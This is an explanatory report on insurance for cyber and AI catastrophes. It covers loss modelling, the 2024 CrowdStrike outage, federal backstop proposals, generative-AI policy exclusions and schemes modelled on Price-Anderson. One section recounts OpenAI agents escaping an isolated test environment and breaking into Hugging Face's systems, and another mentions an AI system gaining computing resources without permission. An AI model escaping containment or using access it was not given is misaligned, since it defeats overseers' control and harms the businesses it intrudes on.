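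However long the outage lasts, the total loss depends on how many customers rely on the cloud provider. If 400 did, each total would be a third higher. Customers may not know whether they rely on it, because a firm that buys nothing from the provider can still lose income in an outage if its booking or payroll company uses it. Some cyber policies also cover this loss, known as contingent business interruption.

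A scenario gives the size of a loss but not its probability. The $210 million outage adds $2.1 million a year to the expected loss if it happens once a century, and $210,000 if it happens once in 1,000 years. Modellers assign each scenario a frequency, partly by judgment, then simulate thousands of possible years. In one of the 10,000 years simulated for a 2019 study, customers lost data through a flaw in Windows 7 and ransomware hit the file-storage company Dropbox.

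As with the terrorism models, the results are an expected yearly loss and the loss at each return period. The return period of a loss is the average number of years between losses at least that large, so a 100-year loss has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year.

### Why published estimates differ

In 2015, Lloyd's and researchers at the University of Cambridge published one of the best-known early scenarios, in which malware damages generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. Lloyd's estimated that this would cost the American economy between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, and insurers between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion.

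*Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), by Guy Carpenter and the cyber risk modeling firm CyberCube, covers only policies sold as cyber insurance. It applies 23 scenarios to a hypothetical portfolio with $2.6 billion in annual premiums, meant to resemble the American market for standalone cyber policies. In the costliest scenario, attackers use an unknown flaw in a leading operating system to destroy data at many companies. Insurers would owe $23.8 billion, more than nine years of premiums, and about 94% of the payout would be for lost income. A long outage at a leading cloud provider would cost them $14.3 billion.

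The table lists these figures alongside later ones. The 2021 estimate is from PropertyCasualty360 (2021), the 2023 estimates are from Advisen's *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* (2023), and the 2026 figures are from the U.S. Department of the Treasury.

| Published | Event | Insured losses counted | Return period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Malware blacks out the north-eastern United States | All kinds of policy | Up to 200 years | $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion |
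| 2019 | Any of 23 scenarios, total for a year | US standalone cyber policies | 100 years | $14.6 billion |
| 2019 | The same | The same | 200 years | $16.1 billion |
| 2019 | Data loss through an operating system | The same | More than 300 years | $23.8 billion |
| 2021 | Cyber losses in general | US commercial property policies | 100 years | $12.5 billion |
| 2023 | Cyber events in three models | Cyber policies worldwide | 50 years | $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion |
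| 2023 | The same | The same | 200 years | $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion |
| 2026 | Ransomware that spreads by itself | Cyber policies of 61 US insurers | 100 years | $3.3 billion |
| 2026 | The same | The same | 1,000 years | $49.2 billion |

Leader's Edge reports that the estimates GAO collected for a single severe incident ran from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion. Much of the spread comes from whether an estimate counts the whole economic loss or only the insured part. Victims bear most of the economic loss themselves. In the Bashe attack, a 2019 Lloyd's scenario about contagious malware, 86% of the loss was uninsured, a gap of $166 billion. That implies about $27 billion for insurers.

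The figures also depend on which policies are counted. Those from 2015 and 2021 include ordinary property insurance, from which insurers have since removed much cyber cover. The 2021 loss was much smaller than the loss from a bad hurricane, but it would still have lowered the rating agency AM Best's capital scores for nearly 20 property insurers, because few of them had planned for it.

The models give different loss estimates even for identical policies. For the 2023 comparison, Guy Carpenter ran the same 1.8 million policies through three commercial models. The highest estimate was more than four times the lowest at a return period of 50 years, and about twice the lowest at 200. The gap is probably wider at 50 years because losses at shorter return periods depend more on the assumed frequency of events. In the Treasury's ransomware scenario, the loss is zero at 50 years and $3.3 billion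 at 100, so a modest change in the assumed frequency could raise the 50-year loss from zero to billions. In rarer, larger events, many customers reach their policy limits, which leaves less room for the estimates to differ.

The Treasury also applied no exclusions, although many of the policies would have excluded attacks by states. Its estimate of $49.2 billion is less than 3% of the portfolio's $1.84 trillion in total policy limits. The limits therefore do little to constrain the estimate, which depends mainly on how many customers the modeller assumes the malware reaches.

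Insurers can reduce catastrophe losses relative to premiums by raising prices and lowering limits. By 2024 CyberCube's extreme scenarios for the world market reached a loss ratio of 234%, according to Beinsure, compared with more than 900% for the worst American scenario of 2019. Insurers did both after 2020, which probably explains part of the difference, but the two figures cover different markets, and the model may also have changed.

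### The outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on a customer's computers and watches for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a faulty update, which crashed machines running Windows. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices (Wells, 2024, *CrowdStrike event to cost cyber insurers up to $1.5bn*). Airlines grounded planes and businesses closed, in some cases for days.

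Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and models their failure, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* gives the breakdown: $1.94 billion in health care, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel. CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits.

Modellers published estimates of the insured loss within about two weeks. CyberCube (2024) estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion for standalone cyber policies worldwide, or roughly 3% to 10% of a year's premiums. Parametrix estimated $540 million to $1.08 billion for the Fortune 500, and Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion (Fortune, 2024). The insurer Coalition estimated up to $960 million for the American market (Zywave, *Modelers predict insured losses of $400M to $1.5B for CrowdStrike outage*,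 2024).

These were forecasts of claims, made before most customers could have worked out their losses. Beazley, a large cyber insurer, said that week that it did not plan to change its guidance to investors, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024).

The market's yearly results are an indirect check on these estimates. A loss ratio of 48.7% on American premiums of about $7.1 billion means roughly $3.4 billion of claims in 2024. If the outage had cost the $960 million Coalition estimated, it would have caused more than a quarter of those claims, and the ratio should have fallen in 2025 without it. The ratio instead rose to 53%, which fits the lower estimates better, though falling prices and slow lawsuits over stolen data also pushed it up.

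Artemis' *CyberCube estimates insured losses from CrowdStrike event at $400m to $1.5bn* reports that a loss of this size should recur every two to six years under CyberCube's model. CyberCube also thought it might be the largest single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance. Both can be true because the market had grown so much. Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, puts global premiums at under $1.5 billion in 2013 and about $15 billion in 2023, so a similar outage in 2013 would have led to far smaller claims.

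As a share of premiums, the CrowdStrike loss has a precedent in NotPetya, which cost insurers less than $500 million under cyber policies in 2017. Global cyber premiums were probably around $4 billion that year, so the loss was up to about a tenth of them. Two such losses in the eight years from 2017 to 2024 average one every four years, which is within CyberCube's range. But two events are a small sample, and starting the period with one of them makes such losses look more frequent. They also provide little evidence about losses that the models expect once in 200 years.

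### What the outage tested

The outage tested whether insurers knew which customers depended on which products. The 2019 study had named failures of operating systems, email services, cloud providers and utilities as the causes of the largest losses, but not failures of security software like CrowdStrike's. Customers had installed that software to prevent attacks, and an insurer that counted it only as a precaution would have missed that many of them depended on the same product. After the outage, insurers could compare their lists of CrowdStrike users with the customers that filed claims.

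Such lists need regular updates as firms adopt new tools. Trout and colleagues want modellers to build similar scenarios for AI, because three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments.

Parametrix's figures imply that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's loss from the outage. Waiting periods probably account for some of the rest, since firms that restored their systems within 8 or 12 hours had no claim for lost income. Retentions may also account for some of it, since large companies usually have large ones. Policies that covered only attacks would have paid nothing, because the cause was a mistake.

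Nobody was trying to prolong the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. The company knew the cause and could tell customers how to repair their machines. The update destroyed no back-ups, and nobody stole data or demanded a ransom. In the Treasury's ransomware scenario, extortion payments make up 21% of the insured loss and restoring data another 13.5%. An attacker could also have waited for firms to recover and then struck again.

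The outage did not test the new war exclusions, because no one had to decide whether a state was responsible. The loss was also too small to show whether reinsurers could pay after a catastrophe. CyberCube said it was far smaller than the losses leading insurers hold capital against.

### Cyber catastrophe bonds

At the top of the 2023 range, a 1-in-200-year loss would exceed two years of the world's cyber premiums. Insurers would pay it from their capital and reinsurance. Some have begun to pass part of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which lose value if the insurer's cyber losses exceed a set level.

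Beazley arranged the first cyber catastrophe bond, for $45 million, in January 2023. Four larger bonds raised another $415 million by the end of that year. Together, the five would have covered between 1% and 3% of the 1-in-200-year loss estimated that summer.

Investors in hurricane bonds can check a model against more than a century of storms, but investors in cyber bonds rely on models whose results can differ fourfold for identical policies. A global outage could also push down the price of shares that cyber bond investors own, a drawback terrorism bonds have too. EIM, which insures energy companies, told the Treasury in 2026 that reinsurance and investors' money for catastrophic cyber terrorism remained limited and uncertain.

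### A cyber attack under the terrorism programme

The US terrorism programme can already cover cyber losses in principle. Treasury guidance of December 2016 confirmed that standalone cyber policies qualify if insurers write them in a covered line. Silent cover in an ordinary policy qualifies on the same condition. Cyber cover written as professional liability does not qualify, and by the Treasury's count at least 11% of the American cyber market falls outside the programme.

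Certification is the larger obstacle. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* summarises GAO's three doubts about whether a cyberattack could be certified. An attack on data may not meet the Act's requirement that it be violent or dangerous to people, property or infrastructure. The attackers may want money or secrets rather than to coerce the population or the government. And the damage may be hard to place inside the United States when the affected computers are in several countries. A fault like CrowdStrike's would not qualify, because it was an accident.

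A combined physical and digital attack would meet the tests more easily. In 2026 the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from such an attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and the cloud services that run there. The three main groups of insurers estimated losses totalling $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion in cyber claims. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and then collect about $6.8 billion from commercial policyholders under the 140% rule.

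The payments would cover almost half of captive insurers' losses, because their deductibles are small, and about a quarter of large ordinary insurers' losses. The Treasury found that some insurers with deductibles above $1 billion might receive nothing even after the catastrophes it modelled.

### Proposals for a federal cyber backstop

Because of these gaps, GAO suggested that any federal help for cyber catastrophes might need its own programme, with clearer conditions for payment and security requirements for the firms it protected. In June 2022 the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's civilian cyber-defence body, began to assess the idea. They finished the first phase, on whether a federal response was warranted, in December 2023 and then turned to what form a response might take, according to the Federal Insurance Office (2024), the Treasury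 unit in charge.

Graham Steele, the Treasury official responsible, tentatively concluded that November that a federal response would cover only catastrophic risk and leave ordinary claims to the private market, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He also argued for deciding before a catastrophe, because waiting would be worse for companies and for the government, which would have to stabilise the economy anyway. The delays in paying South African riot claims in 2021 support his argument, since the state insurer there had no standing guarantee to draw on.

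FDD, another supporter, argued in May 2026 that reinsurers could not resolve the build-up of cyber risk by themselves, and that terrorism was probably only a fraction of what companies buy cyber insurance for. RAND found enough justification to explore federal support and proposed a federal collection of incident data (Livesay 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*). The data would help to price a backstop, whether or not the government charged for it. Corporate risk managers gave conditional support in 2022. Insurance Journal reported that their association wanted any required security controls to match existing standards, and wanted to settle whether the scheme would cover only critical infrastructure.

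Opponents answer that the market has not failed. The state insurance regulators told the Treasury in 2026 that cyber insurance showed no shortage like the one after September 2001. Falling prices and rising limits support their view. The property insurers' main trade association said that large cyber events were hard to model and insure, but that private solutions were developing. Free federal reinsurance could also stop those solutions from growing, as critics say it did for terrorism, and would give insurers less reason to demand better security.

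The case for a backstop is strongest for losses that insurers have already excluded, but not every proposal would cover them. Aon told the Treasury that the hardest risks to insure were widespread infrastructure failure and state attacks that impair a country, and that insurers increasingly exclude or limit both. FDD's programme would concentrate on risks that policies currently cover. Insurers could sell more of their existing cover, but a company whose policy excluded a power cut or a state attack would still have no claim. To change that, Congress would have to make insurers offer the missing cover, as it did for terrorism in 2002.

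FDD had asked the Treasury to use its June 2026 report on terrorism insurance to recommend a separate cyber programme. The Treasury instead recorded the arguments on both sides and said that catastrophic cyber events needed further evaluation. The House and Senate bills to renew the terrorism programme would not create a cyber backstop either.

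## How insurers treat AI losses today

At the end of 2026, most insurance for harm caused by AI systems is silent cover, as most insurance for malware was before NotPetya. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October *Wall Street Journal* article republished by *Hindustan Times*. The estimate can only be rough, because insurers do not record this exposure separately.

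Underwriters may also be too relaxed about AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human oversight. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

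### Which policy would pay

*The End of ‘Silent AI’*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, explains that cover usually depends on the kind of claim rather than the technology involved. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or defames someone, so it would be the first policy to check if a delivery robot hit a pedestrian. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, pays for customers' losses from bad work, such as faulty software. Cyber insurance could pay if a chatbot leaked customers' data, and directors' liability insurance could pay if investors claimed that a company had exaggerated its AI.

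Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, a guide for policyholders, says that property insurance might cover income lost when an AI logistics system fails. That now looks optimistic, because many property policies exclude losses from computer errors under clauses such as LMA 5400.

Some AI losses go uninsured because of exclusions that don't mention AI. If a software company sells a diet-planning chatbot whose advice puts a user in hospital, its general liability policy may exclude the claim because it involves professional services, and its professional liability policy may exclude it because it involves bodily injury. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* argues that policyholders should worry more about old exclusions like these than about the new ones written for AI.

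### Three optional forms and an absolute exclusion

In July 2025 Verisk's ISO unit, which also wrote the standard terrorism exclusion, published exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. They are endorsements, which an insurer may add to its standard policy. Insurers had asked for them, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big I, a trade association of insurance agents. The table compares the three main forms with a broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley.

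| Exclusion | Policies it attaches to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors', professional and fiduciary liability | Any claim connected with the use, deployment or development of AI |

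Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results invented a lawsuit against the company, according to *The coverage gap*, an aicentral newsletter that relays press reports. A business facing such a claim would probably have no general liability cover for the defamation if its policy included either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48. Of the two forms, only CG 40 47 would apply if the AI system had physically injured someone instead.

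The ISO forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. This clearly covers chatbots but probably not a camera system that sorts good parts from bad ones, although an insurer could argue that each classification is a "response". Verisk is considering further forms, including one for AI agents, even though the definition already seems to cover agents built on language models.

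The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, so AI need not be the main cause. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. Jones Day advises buyers to negotiate the removal of "arising out of", and Bloomberg Law notes that some other exclusions are narrower because they apply only to claims "for" a particular loss. Courts interpreted the war exclusions narrowly in the Pan American and Merck cases, and a contractor would argue for the same narrow reading of the AI exclusions. In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Carrier Management that no leading case yet showed how courts would read them.

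Berkley's exclusion applies to far more than generative AI. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which seems to include a spam filter. The exclusion also covers a policyholder's failure to spot AI content made by someone else. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after fraudsters used AI to imitate its staff on a video call. If a company with Berkley's exclusion lost money this way and its shareholders sued the directors for lax controls, the directors could have no cover even though the company had used no AI.

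### From filing to use

An ISO exclusion affects a policyholder only after an insurer files it with a state, the state allows it and the insurer attaches it to that customer's policy. Public counts cover only the filings. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance to contractors, had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

These figures do not give the number of policies with an exclusion or the number of insurers using one. An insurer that filed three forms in 49 states and the District of Columbia could create 150 records, so about 16 such insurers could account for all 2,369 records. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, is therefore misleading, though the article correctly describes the count as filing records. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway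 and AIG had all filed by April. The count also misses some surplus lines insurers, a few of which were already using AI exclusions in 2025.

Insurers' statements to regulators and reporters suggest that use of AI exclusions is still limited. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, and a spokesman later explained that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know in July how many insurers were using them. In November, Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited. George Lewin-Smith, who stood to gain from the exclusions because his company, Testudo, sells AI cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately.

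Buyers are also resisting. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage of Marsh, the world's largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excluded AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a similar warning from Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle. Marsh acts for buyers, so its objections are unsurprising, but its threat is credible while other insurers still offer silent cover. Most buyers of terrorism cover had no such alternative in early 2002.

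Cyber insurers have been the least inclined to exclude AI. Fenwick reports that many treat AI-assisted fraud and hacking as ordinary cyber risks, and some have added wording to confirm this.

### Policies that name AI

A few insurers sell affirmative cover for AI losses. Munich Re covers errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. Armilla and Testudo sell cover through Lloyd's, which also backs the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, co-founded by a former Anthropic employee. Fenwick says these policies are not yet widely adopted.

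Before Testudo's policy launched, Big I described it as covering claims that others make against the policyholder during the policy period. The claims can concern financial loss from wrong AI output, copyright infringement, defamation, injury, property damage or leaked data. The policy was designed for companies that use other firms' AI, and would not yet cover developers or firms that customise a developer's model to build their own product.

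Other affirmative policies have important gaps. Some cover a model only if the buyer has listed it and uses it for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. A buyer whose AI supplier replaces the model halfway through the year might have no cover for the new one. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models.

Sellers have few claims to price from, so many of them rely on simulated tests. Suppose an insurer runs a company's customer-service agent through 10,000 test conversations and finds 20 costly errors. If the agent handles a million conversations a year and each error costs $200:

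expected loss = 1,000,000 × (20 ÷ 10,000) × $200 = $400,000

Chance alone leaves a range of roughly $240,000 to $620,000, narrow enough to set a price. But the insurer has to assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, and it needs an estimate of what each error costs.

This method works much less well for rare disasters. If the insurer saw no dangerous failure in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, or 300 a year. A larger test would lower that upper limit, but it would not show whether the same fault could affect hundreds of policyholders on the same day.

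Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, think companies could buy cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. But they advise insurers to exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying AI model. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a co-author, told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. He was more worried about a fault in a widely used model causing thousands of claims at once.

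### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, considers which insurance policies might cover losses from such an attack. The table applies its reasoning to this breach, assuming typical policy wording. The companies' own policies may differ.

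| Policyholder | Policy | Why it might pay | What the insurer could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Cyber | The agents gained unauthorised access, and it rarely matters who or what did so | Little, unless the policy excludes AI |
| OpenAI | Cyber | The policy may cover "system failure" | Whether agents acting outside OpenAI's systems count as a failure of those systems |
| OpenAI | Professional liability | OpenAI may have failed to take reasonable steps to contain the agents | Whether it did anything wrong, and whether the harm was intentional |
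| OpenAI | General liability | People with no contract with OpenAI may sue | Whether lost data is property damage, and any generative AI exclusion |
| OpenAI | Directors' liability | Investors or regulators may accuse directors of mismanaging the risk | What the directors knew, and any AI exclusion |
| Hugging Face's customers | Cyber | They may lose income while a supplier is down | Whether the policy covers failures at suppliers |

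The victim's cover is therefore simpler than that of the developer, OpenAI, which would have to overcome more objections. The war exclusions would not apply, because no state was behind the attack. If OpenAI's general liability policy included the CG 40 47 exclusion, it would probably bar a claim under that policy, because the agents generate text and code.

Many liability policies also exclude harm that the policyholder intended. Stewarts argues that intent is a human state of mind, so an agent's apparently deliberate attack should not count as a deliberate act by its operator. An insurer could respond by looking for intent in how people instructed and supervised the agent. Courts have not yet settled the question.

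Whether insurers count the attacks as one event or many could matter as much as who is to blame. Suppose a developer's policy has a retention of $5 million and a limit of $50 million, both per event, and its agents' intrusions cost 20 companies $4 million each. If each intrusion is a separate event, every loss falls below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. If all 20 are one event, the loss is $80 million and the insurer pays $50 million.

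David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny directors cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement with the government. He saw this as a way to give the agreement force, but it could also discourage companies from putting safety problems in writing.

Neither company appears to have announced an insurance claim over the intrusion, and no insurer appears to have commented on one. Companies seldom publicise claims, so some may exist.

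### What Anthropic disclosed about its own cover

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before its first public sale of shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that Anthropic may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings do not show that Anthropic had tried to buy this cover and failed.

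The account of past losses in Anthropic's IPO filing is firmer evidence. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*, Anthropic paid $300 million of that in 2025 and still had $1.2 billion recorded as a liability in June 2026.

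Sellers also reports rising costs for directors' cover and unlimited indemnities, which are promises to pay other parties' losses. These promises could matter more if insurers exclude AI, because customers without cover would seek payment from the developer, and one fault could bring claims from many of them at once.

Anthropic has much more money than any AI policy now offers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, so a $50 million policy would equal about 0.04% of that. Lewin-Smith of Testudo says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. For now, a small policy mainly helps them show regulators and investors that an outside insurer has examined the risk. Anthropic's funds are a weaker safeguard than they look, because it has committed about $450 billion to cloud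 computing over the next seven to ten years.

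## Proposals for covering catastrophic AI harm

An insurance policy with a $50 million limit would pay a thousandth of a $50 billion loss. Researchers have proposed several ways to cover the rest. Most borrow from the American scheme for nuclear accidents, which combines private insurance with a levy on every reactor owner.

### The Price-Anderson scheme

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities were largely refusing to build nuclear plants without affordable liability insurance. The Act covers the public's injuries, property damage and evacuation costs from an accident. It channels liability to the plant's operator, so the companies that design and supply reactors do not each need cover for the same accident.

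According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, private insurers pay the first $500 million of claims at each site. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025, or 0.3% of the limit. If claims go higher, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor and $15 billion in total. They pay nothing towards this until an accident happens. If a court finds that the money may run out, they owe up to 5% more, which brings the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion.

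Trout and colleagues describe the government as paying whatever exceeds the industry's share, for which they use an older figure of about $13 billion. But the Act only requires Congress to consider whether victims need more relief, and it does not specify where the money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018). Reactor owners can also pay in instalments, which in 2018 were capped at $19 million per reactor a year. At that rate, paying $158 million would take more than eight years, or somewhat less now, since the cap rises with inflation.

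Three Mile Island is the scheme's best-known test. Insurers had cover in place for evacuated families by the time the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave. They paid about $71 million, including the cost of lawsuits that lasted until 2003. By 2018 no accident had used up the private cover, so the industry levy was still untried.

American property and liability policies outside the nuclear insurance scheme all exclude nuclear accidents, so none covers them silently. Insurers are adding AI exclusions before any comparable scheme exists for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

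### A $50 billion loss under two sets of rules

Suppose one developer's AI agent goes out of control and damages payment and logistics systems, costing other businesses $50 billion. The table applies the nuclear rules with their actual numbers, then with five AI developers in place of 95 reactors. The last column uses the 2026 terrorism formula. It assumes that Congress has extended the terrorism programme to AI accidents, that the victims' own policies cover the loss, and that the affected insurers collect a tenth of the market's premiums.

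| Who bears the loss | Nuclear rules, 95 reactors | Nuclear rules, five AI developers | Terrorism formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Levy on the industry | $15.8 billion | $0.8 billion | none |
| Surcharge on all commercial policyholders | none | none | $48.7 billion |
| Treasury | nothing unless Congress votes for it | nothing unless Congress votes for it | pays $34.8 billion, then gains $13.9 billion |
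| Victims | $33.7 billion | $48.7 billion | only what exceeds their policy limits |

The nuclear levy falls on the industry that created the risk, but it works because it is split among 95 reactors. Five AI developers would each have to pledge about $3.2 billion to raise as much. That is about 7% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its June 2026 rate of about $47 billion.

Under the terrorism formula, most victims would receive their money, but businesses that had never used AI would help repay the Treasury through a surcharge. The developer would pay only its own share of that surcharge unless the victims' insurers sued it. This arrangement suits an attack by outsiders better than an accident for which one company is responsible.

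### A tower of private and public money

Trout and colleagues propose layers of cover in which private money pays first and the government pays the excess. They think private insurers could bear a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars, though it would strain them. Developers would add to this by forming a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The mutual would follow the example of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, through which American utilities insure the cost of cleaning up their own plants. Catastrophe bonds would contribute a little more.

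The tower would also need changes to liability law. A developer would be liable for certain catastrophes even if it had taken reasonable care. If the damages bankrupted it, the other developers might have to pay the rest. In return for its promise, the government could demand security measures, openness and premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private tester could produce.

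The proposal does not give the sizes of the layers or define the event that would release federal money. If Congress copied the terms of the terrorism insurance program, a mutual with $1 billion of yearly premiums would bear $10.2 billion of a $50 billion loss, and the Treasury would pay $39.8 billion. A new mutual would not have $10 billion unless its members supplied it.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares six possible structures and finds that a terrorism-style backstop has the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest political prospects. No AI failure has yet hit many policies at once and forced the government to act. Trout and colleagues want a decision before that happens. They warn that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers would withdraw cover as they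 did after September 2001. The evidence from 2002 suggests that withdrawn cover delayed some large property deals, but not that it froze the economy on anything like that scale.

### Compulsory cover through a mutual

In his 2025 article, Trout argues for a law requiring a few leading developers to insure themselves against named catastrophes. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from such a law. He states in the article that the company did not fund the research.

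Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, NBCR harms or breakdowns among many interacting AI agents. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not be a captive that covers only its parent company. Nuclear law is less strict on this last point. According to the text published by OpenJurist, operators can count self-insurance towards the first layer of cover.

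The insurer would pay once the developer was liable for one of the named catastrophes. Victims would depend on the developer's own assets for losses above the policy limit. A $2 billion policy would pay 4% of the $50 billion loss.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover, but probably not much more than $500 million, at 6% to 10% of the limit a year. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which is 20 to 33 times what nuclear sites pay per dollar of cover. Ignoring its other costs, an insurer charging these rates would break even if it paid out the full limit once every 10 to 17 years.

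Because insurers would not offer enough cover voluntarily, Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to agree, it would carry out a threat to make insurers sell the cover through a joint underwriting association, at a higher price. A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to inspect one another's systems. As the only insurer, it would also keep the benefit of its safety research, which competing insurers could otherwise copy.

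A single insurer can have a bad incentive too. Under ordinary negligence law, a company owes damages only if it took less care than it should have, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covered every developer could pay out less by keeping the industry's standards low. For this reason, Trout prefers strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm it causes, however careful it was.

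The pool would also be very small. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at those rates, the mutual would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year. One full loss would use up 2 to 3.3 years of premiums from all five.

### Catastrophe bonds as a source of prices

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers could also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Developers would pay the interest, and a company set up for the purpose would hold the investors' money in safe assets in case a defined AI catastrophe happened.

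The plan assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors in such an uncertain risk would want a further four to six times that amount, so:

yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money raised

Five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 1% of the $50 billion loss. The proposal describes a hoped-for market of $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Each developer's interest rate would vary with an independent index of its safety practices, so a safer company would pay less.

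They also value the bonds for the information in their prices. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible rate, they argue, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But a price of 12% implies an expected loss of 2.4% if investors demand five times the expected loss, and 4% if they demand three times. Investors might also refuse the bonds because, as with terrorism and cyber bonds, a disaster would also reduce the value of their shares. Trout and colleagues add that investors know far less than developers do, so someone would still have to inspect the systems before a price was very informative.

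The trigger is the hardest part of such a bond to write, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* gives the lack of an accepted trigger as the reason no such bonds exist. Court awards would measure the damage accurately but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining computing resources without permission, would release the money quickly, but the event and a disaster could each happen without the other. Industry-wide losses are a third possible trigger, though a careless developer would then share the cost of its failures with careful ones.

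### A government fee set by survey

Before the mandate proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government insure developers directly. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their probability in a yearly survey. For a $50 billion disaster with a probability of 0.1%, the fee would be $50 million. If the experts' estimates ran from 0.01% to 1%, the fee could be from $5 million to $500 million.

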